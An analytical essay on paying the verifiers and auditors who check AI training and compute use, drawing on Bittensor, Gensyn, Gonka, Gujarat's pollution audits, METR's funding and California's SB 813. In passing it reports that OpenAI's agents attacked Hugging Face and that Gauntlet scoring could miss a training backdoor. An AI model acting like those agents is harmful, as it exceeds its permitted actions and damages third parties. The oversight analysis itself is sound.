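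Copiers saved the cost of checking and also earned more per TAO staked than the honest verifiers they copied. Honest verifiers disagree a little, and each disagreement reduces somebody's pay, but a copier that submits the median avoids most of this loss. The higher earnings would have given delegators seeking the highest return reason to choose a copier even if it passed on none of the money it saved. Taostats' *Weight Copying* warns that copying pushes the real work onto fewer verifiers.

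Bittensor's main countermeasure, Commit Reveal, encrypts the scores and publishes them only after a delay, so copiers see old scores. Early versions relied on verifiers to reveal their own scores, and copiers revealed theirs only when it would help their ratings. Version 3.0 followed in December 2024, according to Taostats' *Commit Reveal 3.0*, and the current version reveals every score automatically. But Bittensor's *Commit Reveal* lists the feature as off by default, so each subnet's owner has to turn it on. Some subnets have also tried to block copiers from their data.

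It is hard to tell how well this has worked. Bittensor says the copiers' higher earnings are in the past, but its guides give no figures for copying before and after the change. Bittensor also acknowledges that copying is still profitable if contributors' rankings barely change during the delay. *Capcomp pays for terseness, not capability* (2026), an anonymous analysis of one subnet in September 2026, found that the subnet's two verifiers had submitted identical scores taken from the operator's reports, which the subnet's rules allow.

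The limitation would be serious for replay, because a lazy verifier can submit "pass" every time without seeing anyone else's verdict. Commit Reveal would be more useful combined with flags, because verifiers would then have a reason to copy each other's labels.

Even if copying has fallen, it would be difficult to credit any one measure, because Bittensor changed other rules while it was tackling the problem. It gave each subnet its own token in February 2025, halved the supply of new TAO in December 2025, and introduced a new formula for dividing TAO between subnets in June 2026. Taostats' *Protocol Changes* lists several more, including collateral for contributors.

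Until February 2025, Bittensor's 64 largest verifiers set each subnet's share of new TAO. Bittensor now uses the market prices of the subnets' tokens instead. The change was partly a response to something close to bribery. Bittensor's *Dynamic TAO* describes subnet owners who offered verifiers a share of their revenue, or other inducements, for a larger allocation. Both sides gained at the expense of better subnets. In TAO Daily's *Const Explains Root Reborn*, a co-founder says the old system's weakness was that bad allocations didn't affect a verifier's return.

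### How the training subnets check contributions

The best-known training run on Bittensor produced Covenant-72B, a language model with 72 billion parameters. Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026) report in *Covenant-72B* that at least 70 participants contributed, each with at least eight high-end GPUs. Anyone with the hardware could join. Two smaller projects, Prime Intellect's INTELLECT-1 and Psyche Consilience, had admitted only approved participants, so they had less need to check strangers' work.

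Verifiers on Covenant-72B didn't replay the training. They used a system called Gauntlet, which Lidin and colleagues had tried earlier on a model with 1.2 billion parameters. In each round, contributors train their own copies of the model and submit a compressed update. A verifier then tests whether the update improves the model's predictions, using the score

L(θ, D) − L(θ − βΔ, D).

Here, θ is the current model, Δ is the contributor's update, D is a small sample of data, and L is the loss, which measures how badly the model predicts the sample. The factor β shrinks the update to make the score less noisy. A positive score means the update helped.

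A contributor could still earn a good score by copying another contributor's update. To prevent this, the network assigns data to each contributor, and the verifier scores each update on both that data and a random sample. An update should improve the model more on the data used to produce it than on the random sample. If a contributor's updates repeatedly fail to show this pattern, its rating falls. The verifier also runs quick checks on whether updates arrive on time and whether the contributor's model is still synchronized with the others.

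These checks take much less computing than replay because the verifier only runs the model on small samples. In the earlier run, verifiers compared just five contributors per round and built up ratings over time. RalphLabsAI similarly keeps verification cheap on another training subnet, where contributors pay for the heavy computing.

The Covenant-72B run received updates from an average of 24.4 participants per round and used those from 16.9. It never used updates from more than 20 at once, so some of the rejected updates may have been good, and the rejection rate does not measure cheating.

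Unlike replay, Gauntlet also lets a verifier reward useful updates without establishing exactly how anyone produced them. Lidin and colleagues designed it this way so that contributors would be free to improve on the standard training method, for example by using more data. This suits an open project that wants a good model, but it would not satisfy a regulator who needs to know what computation took place. It might also miss a backdoor that barely affects the average loss, and Lidin and colleagues acknowledge that malicious behaviour could escape the scoring system.

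The verifier with the largest stake had particular influence over the earlier run. To keep the system simple, Lidin and colleagues let it publish the list of accepted contributors and the checkpoints that newcomers used. They suggest decentralising both jobs later.

### After Covenant-72B

Work on the subnet soon stopped. TAO Daily's *Why is Templar (SN3) Currently Burning 95% to 100% of Miner Emissions?* reports that, after the run ended in March 2026, the subnet destroyed nearly all its contributors' pay. Bittensor's formulas calculate verifiers' pay separately, so verifiers should have kept earning their 41% even with hardly any training to check. A fixed fee per task would have paid them almost nothing, though some might have left as a result.

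On April 9, Covenant AI, the company that ran the subnet, announced that it was leaving Bittensor. The Block's *'It is decentralization theatre'* reports Covenant's complaint that Bittensor co-founder Jacob Steeves still controlled the network. Steeves denied Covenant's allegation that he could suspend a subnet's payments, according to The Block's *Bittensor co-founder denies suspending subnet emissions after Covenant AI exit* (2026). TAO fell 15% after the announcement.

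In the running example, a fall of that size would cut a 50% return paid in TAO from $5,000 to $4,250 a year, below the $4,500 cost of checks and standby.

TAO Daily's *Teutonic Is Live* reports that one of Bittensor's founders relaunched the subnet as Teutonic four days after Covenant left. Its verifiers test each submitted model on 10,000 samples, and the model with the lowest loss wins. By about June 2026, the subnet was training a 24-billion-parameter model, according to TAO Daily's *Teutonic (SN3) Is Cooking a 24B Looped Transformer*. Connito AI, another training subnet, also scores submitted models by loss, and uses a shared random seed to stop contributors from predicting the test data. Neither method checks how a contributor trained its model.

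*Bittensor Subnet 47* comes closer to the sampling used in replay schemes. Contributors continue training a 4-billion-parameter model and commit 10,000 rows of records before they know which ones verifiers will check. Verifiers recalculate the rewards in the records and replay 320 randomly chosen rows. If a contributor faked 1% of the rows, and a replay always exposed a fake, verifiers would catch at least one of them about 96% of the time. They would catch a single faked row only 3.2% of the time. The audit appears to cover the model's recorded attempts at tasks, not the adjustments to its parameters, so it would not prove that the contributor trained the model as declared.

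### Gensyn's disputes

Gensyn's approach is closer to what a regulator would need, because Verde can establish whether a computation followed its instructions. But Gensyn says it has deployed Verde in Judge, a system for AI evaluations rather than training. It describes the cheaper, single-verifier scheme for training as an extension of Verde, and doesn't specify what the verifier would be paid.

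Gensyn has a live training environment, RL Swarm, which anyone could join on the company's test network in May 2026, according to BlockEden.xyz's *Gensyn RL Swarm* (2026). Gensyn's main network was also running by then, and Binance's *Gensyn's Vision* dates the launch of Delphi, the first major application on that network, to April 22. None of this is evidence that Gensyn pays people to replay training.

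Judge produces evaluations that anyone can repeat and challenge. BlockEden.xyz's *Gensyn Judge* (2026) presents it as an advantage that challengers can be outsiders with no financial interest in the result. Such challengers are more independent than Bittensor's verifiers, whose pay depends on agreeing with each other, but they also have no financial reason to look for errors. Unless Gensyn pays for checks in some other way, Judge has to rely on volunteers or on users who care about a particular result.

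When Gensyn began selling its token in December 2025, it said that the token would coordinate payments, staking and governance. In August 2026, Staking Rewards, a site that tracks returns on staked tokens, listed no reward rate, total stake or number of active verifiers for Gensyn, though the site may have lacked the data. Gensyn's litepaper, an older design paper, is not a safe guide to the live system. Own Your Mind, a review site, reported in April 2026 that Gensyn had marked the litepaper as outdated without publishing a full replacement.

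### Gonka's mixed rewards

Gonka, a network that runs AI models for paying users, combines a regular payment with fees. Its participants, called hosts, answer users' prompts and check samples of each other's answers, but they don't verify training.

According to Gonka's *Rewards*, the network regularly pays hosts from a fixed daily pool of newly created coins, which is about 323,000 at launch and halves roughly every four years. It divides the pool according to how much computing power each host has proved it can supply. Hosts receive users' fees separately, in proportion to the work they do.

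The combination resembles a retainer plus a fee per task. The regular payment depends on a host's computing power, so unlike with a stake-based return, a host can't increase it just by locking up more money. But the pool is fixed, so newcomers still reduce everyone else's share. As of March 2026, hosts also had to wait for their money, because the network released each reward gradually over 180 days.

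Gonka pays no separate fee for checking, but a host that fails to complete its checks can't collect its reward for the day. Before the day begins, each host commits to a secret random number that determines which answers it will check. The host reveals the number afterwards so the network can confirm that it didn't pick easy cases.

Withholding a whole day's reward could be a strong incentive. If a day's checks cost a host 5% of its daily reward, the network would need to catch only 5% of the hosts who skipped them to cancel out the average saving. But the secret number proves only that a host selected the right answers to check. A host could pass that test and still approve every answer without looking, so Gonka would need another way to detect this.

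Hosts face tougher penalties for bad service to users. If a host gives too many invalid answers or misses more than about 10% of requests, the network removes it from the active list, takes part of its collateral and cancels its rewards for the day. The network also takes collateral from hosts that fail random tests of their computing power.

Gonka's checking system was still changing in late 2026. *Network Updates* (2026) records an upgrade to the main network on October 7 and a vote on October 11 on another package of changes, which would fix problems with validation and reduce repeated checks. Any change in hosts' behaviour around that time could have come from the software rather than the rewards.

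Comparing the three networks wouldn't isolate the effect of pay either, because their verifiers do different work. Verifiers on Bittensor mostly judge whether a contribution is useful, those on Gensyn repeat evaluations, and those on Gonka check answers to prompts. According to their published rules, none of the networks pays some verifiers a fixed fee and others a return on stake for replaying the same training runs.

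## How could a regulator or treaty body pay verifiers?

An open network requires stakes partly to stop one owner from posing as many verifiers. A regulator or treaty body wouldn't need stakes for that, because it would know which organisations it had hired and could dismiss, sue or disqualify them. But it would have few verifiers to choose from, because a verifier needs a copy of a checkpoint to replay a stage, and neither a leading AI company nor a state would hand over its model to anyone who could afford a deposit. With a small pool, choosing verifiers at random gives less protection, and verifiers may have to bargain with companies many times their size.

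### Accounting for all of a company's chips

A government that wants to slow AI development needs to know what all of a company's chips were doing, so replaying declared runs isn't enough. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes a way to find out.

Each company would log every workload, recording who started it, how many GPU-hours it used and, for research, the code and data. The company would convert hours on different chips into a common unit, then use AI classifiers and staff to identify "capabilities" work, meaning work that helps make AI more capable. It would publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks, and a third-party auditor would verify them. In one example, capabilities research uses 64% of the computing, serving customers uses 19%, and 7% of the capacity is idle.

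Dean and Larsen think this basic method wouldn't withstand a company under strong pressure to cheat. The company could use outside computing that never enters the log, or mislabel capabilities research. They argue that additional measures could limit the error to about 6%, but this figure is an estimate, not a trial result.

An error of 6% of all computing would hardly matter for confirming the example cut in capabilities research, from 66% of computing to 20%. It would matter much more under a ban on training runs above a certain size, because 6% of a large company's chips might be enough for a banned run.

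The company would also describe perhaps 30 of its non-capabilities projects, drawn at random in proportion to the computing they used. If a tenth of that computing were really capabilities research, the sample would include some of it 96% of the time, but somebody would still have to recognise it. Replay can confirm that a job ran on the code and data in the log, but it can't show whether an experiment counts as capabilities research. Honest auditors may disagree about that, so slashing whoever is in the minority would punish honest work. Paying a flat fee for classification and reserving penalties for false records and faked replays would be safer.

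In their 2025 report *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues judge that states can't yet verify treaty rules about computing in data centres, but could after about five years of serious effort. Their assumptions are deliberately pessimistic, for example that developers can easily spread a training run over many small sites. One of their schemes would put special verification hardware in data centres and create a separate data centre, inspected by all sides, where they could run checks without exposing each other's secrets. Most of the money would be spent before the first check, so fees per task are unlikely to finance the scheme.

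### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The best field evidence on fixed fees comes from environmental auditing. In Gujarat, India, some industrial plants had to hire private auditors, who measured their pollution three times a year and reported to the state regulator. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a new system for two years, randomly assigning 233 of 473 plants to it and leaving the rest in the old one. J-PAL's *Improving Third-Party Audits and Regulatory Compliance in India* describes how the two systems differed.

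| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of auditor | The plant chose | Random assignment |
| Payment | The plant paid a price it had negotiated | 45,000 rupees per audit from a central pool |
| Repeat checks | None | Engineering colleges repeated 20% of readings, without warning |
| Pay for accuracy | None | Added in the second year |

Under the old system, auditors systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were typically higher. Auditors under the new system were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant complied. The plants then cut their pollution by about 0.2 standard deviations on average. According to *Unique study reduces pollution in India* (2013), the regulator used the new reports to enforce the law, and the plants' air and water pollution fell significantly within six months.

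This is strong evidence for the whole package, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the fixed fee. Every plant in the new system got randomly assigned auditors, central payment and repeat checks at the same time, so no auditors received a fixed fee while the plants still chose them. Comparing the two years wouldn't isolate the effect of the accuracy pay either, because auditors and plants had also had a year to get used to the system.

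The fixed fee probably wasn't enough by itself. In the model used so far, a 20% chance of detection deters a verifier with no future work only if the fee is at least five times the cost of an honest check and the payer withholds it from anyone caught. In the first year of the experiment, auditors' pay didn't depend on accuracy. They may have worried about losing later work, or they may have no longer had a reason to please the plants.

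Pollution violations were common in Gujarat, so a careful auditor would find plenty of them, and the main problem was that auditors served their clients. If nearly all AI trainers are honest, even an independent verifier faces the verifier's dilemma, since it has little reason to run checks that rarely find cheating. Repeat checks should work better for training than for pollution, though, because a plant's emissions can change between readings, while an honest replay should closely match the original run.

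The researchers raised the money for the central pool, so the experiment didn't test whether a regulator could sustain one. Gujarat did keep part of the system. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* reports that the regulator issued guidelines in 2015 requiring random assignment.

### Who pays AI evaluators now

In late 2026, outside evaluators of AI companies mostly assess models and safety practices, not computing. They also face the question of who should pay them.

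METR, a nonprofit that studies whether developers could lose control of AI agents, relies mainly on donations. It takes no money from AI companies and refuses donations from employees of the leading ones, but it uses a lot of free computing from the companies. In August 2026, METR (2026) reported on an attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. METR took no payment for the investigation but used about $400,000 of free OpenAI credits. Stan (2026), in *California is deciding who may verify AI*, adds that METR spent these credits on a model from the same family as one involved in the attack.

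OpenAI was therefore covering part of the cost of checking. It couldn't pay a larger fee for a favourable verdict, but a company in that position can offer less access next time after an unfavourable one. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) cites METR's disclosure that free computing and access to unreleased models give METR a reason to stay on good terms with the companies.

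Evaluators also have little power to insist on proper conditions. NPR reports that SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models' abilities in biology, agreed to a five-day evaluation of an OpenAI model but got only four working days. According to a voluntary industry standard, evaluations often need at least 20 working days.

Anthropic has gone further and brought in evaluators from the consulting firm Accenture, who will have access similar to an employee's. Accenture also promotes Anthropic's tools to other companies under a separate business relationship. Krywko reports in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that Anthropic's chief executive wants embedded evaluators to confirm whether a company is really slowing its development, which would bring them closer to auditing compute. Lilian Edwards, a law professor, told Krywko that the arrangement was "an absolute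 recipe for cultural capture." Regularly replacing the evaluators might help, as changing the pairings did in Abbink's bribery experiment, but each new team would need time to learn how the company works.

The largest new source of work is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six companies signed on September 29, 2026. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as voluntary. Each company promises to have an external auditor or evaluator assess whether its safety controls work. According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, there is no government-appointed auditor or single testing method. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports that the companies agreed to hire their auditors by December 31 but have no deadline for finishing the audits. Each company hires its own auditor,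 much as the plants did under Gujarat's old system.

A California law lets designated AI verifiers charge the companies they assess reasonable market rates, as long as neither the payment nor its amount depends on the result. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the law, SB 813, on September 9, 2026, and GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) reproduces the text. The law creates a voluntary state designation for "independent verification organizations" with expertise in assessing AI risks, but it doesn't require anyone to have an audit. It gave the state until January 2028 to set the criteria, though Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* (2026) reports that Newsom later moved the deadline up to May 1, 2027.

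SB 813 thus requires equal pay for either verdict on a single job, but it doesn't stop a company from choosing a more lenient auditor for the next one. In the running example, a verifier's future work is worth about $1,238 after standby costs. If an independent payer assigns that work, fear of losing it discourages laziness. But if the trainer assigns it, a verifier who honestly reports that a run failed still collects $125 but may lose the $1,238, which gives the verifier a reason to pass the run instead.

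### The credit-rating objection

Scholl's *Don't let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety* compares this kind of market to the credit ratings market before the 2008 financial crisis. Banks paid government-certified agencies to rate packages of loans. If an agency wouldn't give a package the top rating, the bank could take it to a more compliant competitor. An agency that refused lost business immediately, while the penalties for bad ratings came years later and never threatened its survival. Scholl expects AI verifiers to meet the government's minimum rules and otherwise compete on speed and cost. Some customers might prefer a lenient verifier, because much of the harm from an unsafe model would fall on other people.

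Scholl was replying to Andrew Freedman, whose nonprofit, Fathom, promotes independent verification organisations. Freedman argues that they would keep technical findings separate from political decisions. Under the Fathom plan, the government could withdraw the licence of a verifier that failed to ensure its safety standards, and competition would encourage verifiers to develop better tests. Scholl points out that the rating agencies had government certification too. Random assignment would stop companies from shopping around, but Scholl thinks it would also remove the competition that is supposed to improve the tests.

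That tradeoff is less serious for replay. Tests of a model's dangerous abilities are still immature, so new methods are valuable, but the payer can specify the procedure for replay. Verifiers could compete on quality to enter a pool, and the regulator could then draw from it at random. By repeating some of the checks, the regulator could also expose a false verdict within weeks, instead of waiting for a crisis. The objection is stronger for classifying computing, because a company could look for an auditor who defines safety research broadly.

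The regulator would still need to fund the pool. Each check of the $300 million run discussed earlier cost about $300,000. With the running example's 25% margin, five verifiers would charge about $1.9 million in total, or 0.6% of the cost of the run. A levy on AI companies could cover that, but a levy on declared runs alone would give companies another reason to hide some, so a charge on installed chips would be safer.

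### Bonds, liability and licences

A named verifier could post a bond like the one Becker and Stigler proposed, with a bank or court holding the money. A $10 million bond would cost $500,000 a year at the usual 5% cost of capital, or $100,000 per job for a firm that does five a year. A large consulting firm could probably afford this, but a nonprofit that depends on donations might not. A high bond could therefore favour the firms most likely to have other business with the companies they check.

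Legal liability doesn't tie up money in advance, and it could exceed any practical bond. But a court has to establish fault, which may take years. At a 5% discount rate, a $10 million penalty ten years from now is worth about $6.1 million today, and a manager who will have left by then may ignore it. Penalties can also be small. Scholl cites the accountants for FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange that collapsed, who paid $745,000.

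SB 813 uses liability less directly. If somebody sues a developer over harm from an AI system, an audit under the law's standards is relevant evidence but doesn't settle the case. An earlier version, included in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), would have given more protection to developers whose models a designated organisation had certified. The court would have presumed that they took reasonable care unless the other side proved otherwise.

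The final wording seems better for honest auditing. The presumption would have helped a developer equally whether its certifier was lenient or strict. Under the law as signed, a court can give a careless audit little weight, so a developer has some reason to pay for a careful one.

A licence that the regulator can withdraw also acts as a stake, worth the profit the verifier would lose without it. Suppose a firm makes $2 million a year from licensed audits and expects to keep the licence for another five years. At a 5% discount rate, the licence is worth about $8.7 million. If repeat checks expose a false report 20% of the time, and the regulator withdraws the licence in half of those cases, the firm's expected loss from filing one is about $870,000. That would deter it from skipping a check to save $300,000, but not from taking a $2 million bribe.

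A licence doesn't require spare capital, so smaller organisations can take part. But the threat of losing it would be a weaker deterrent if fees fell. A nonprofit would be hurt more by losing its role and reputation than by losing the income.

California is moving towards such a system. Mondaq describes a companion law, AB 1405, under which anyone who audits whether AI controls comply with state law must register from 2029. The state can remove an auditor from the register for a confirmed violation. The law also bars auditors from reviewing their own earlier work or taking a job when another business interest would probably impair their objectivity. That might rule out an arrangement like Accenture's if the work counted as a covered audit.

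SB 813 requires the state's procedures for suspending or ending an auditor's designation to consider misrepresentations, conflicts of interest and conduct that reasonably casts doubt on the auditor's competence. A regulator could therefore act on a pattern of suspicious work that would not be sufficient proof for slashing. But the threat of disqualification is only believable if the regulator is willing to lose the verifier. Scholl notes that governments have avoided destroying large accounting firms because so few would remain. If only three organisations can check a frontier training run, disqualifying one removes a third of the capacity. Paying retainers to spare verifiers would make the threat more believable.

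### When states check each other

Money at risk is a weaker deterrent for a state's own inspectorate. If national inspectors check companies in their own country, one government may control both the trainer and the verifier, and could then obtain a false report without paying a bribe. A treaty body could require each state to post a deposit. But if evading the treaty is worth $10 billion to a government, and other states can prove only one false report in 20, the deposit would have to be $200 billion to deter it.

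Even a large fine for a false report would come from the national budget, not from the officials who approved the report. A government that expects a military advantage may not care much about the money. It could also refuse to pay, so the treaty body would have to collect a deposit in advance. Even a deposit too small to deter a rich state from false reporting might keep a poor state from joining the treaty.

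Inspectors from a rival state have a reason to look carefully even without a bounty, because their own government wants to know what they find. They may also have a reason to make false accusations, so their findings should rest on evidence that others can check, such as a replay in a data centre that both sides have inspected.

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states don't divert nuclear material to weapons, pays its inspectors salaries instead of relying on stakes or fees per inspection. Member states fund most of its regular budget through assessed contributions, annual dues based largely on the size of each country's economy. A state owes its dues whether inspectors visit often or not at all. It can object to particular inspectors, which gives it a little of the power that Gujarat's plants had, but it doesn't negotiate their pay.

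Assessed contributions keep inspectors available, much as a retainer does. Suppose an AI treaty body employs ten teams at $2 million each per year. The total of $20 million works out to $200,000 per check in a year with 100 checks and $2 million per check in a year with ten. If the treaty body instead paid $250,000 per check, the teams would earn only $2.5 million in a year with ten checks, enough to support one team. The other nine might have disbanded by the time the next large training run began.

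The arrangement depends on states paying on time, so a major contributor can put pressure on the organisation by paying late. Under the IAEA's statute, a member that owes two years' dues can lose its vote, but this penalty doesn't cover verifiers' salaries in the meantime. A treaty body could collect dues in advance and keep a year's costs in reserve.

Salaries don't discourage inspectors from skipping checks, so the treaty body would still have to repeat some checks, preferably with a second team from different countries, and dismiss inspectors who had skipped theirs.
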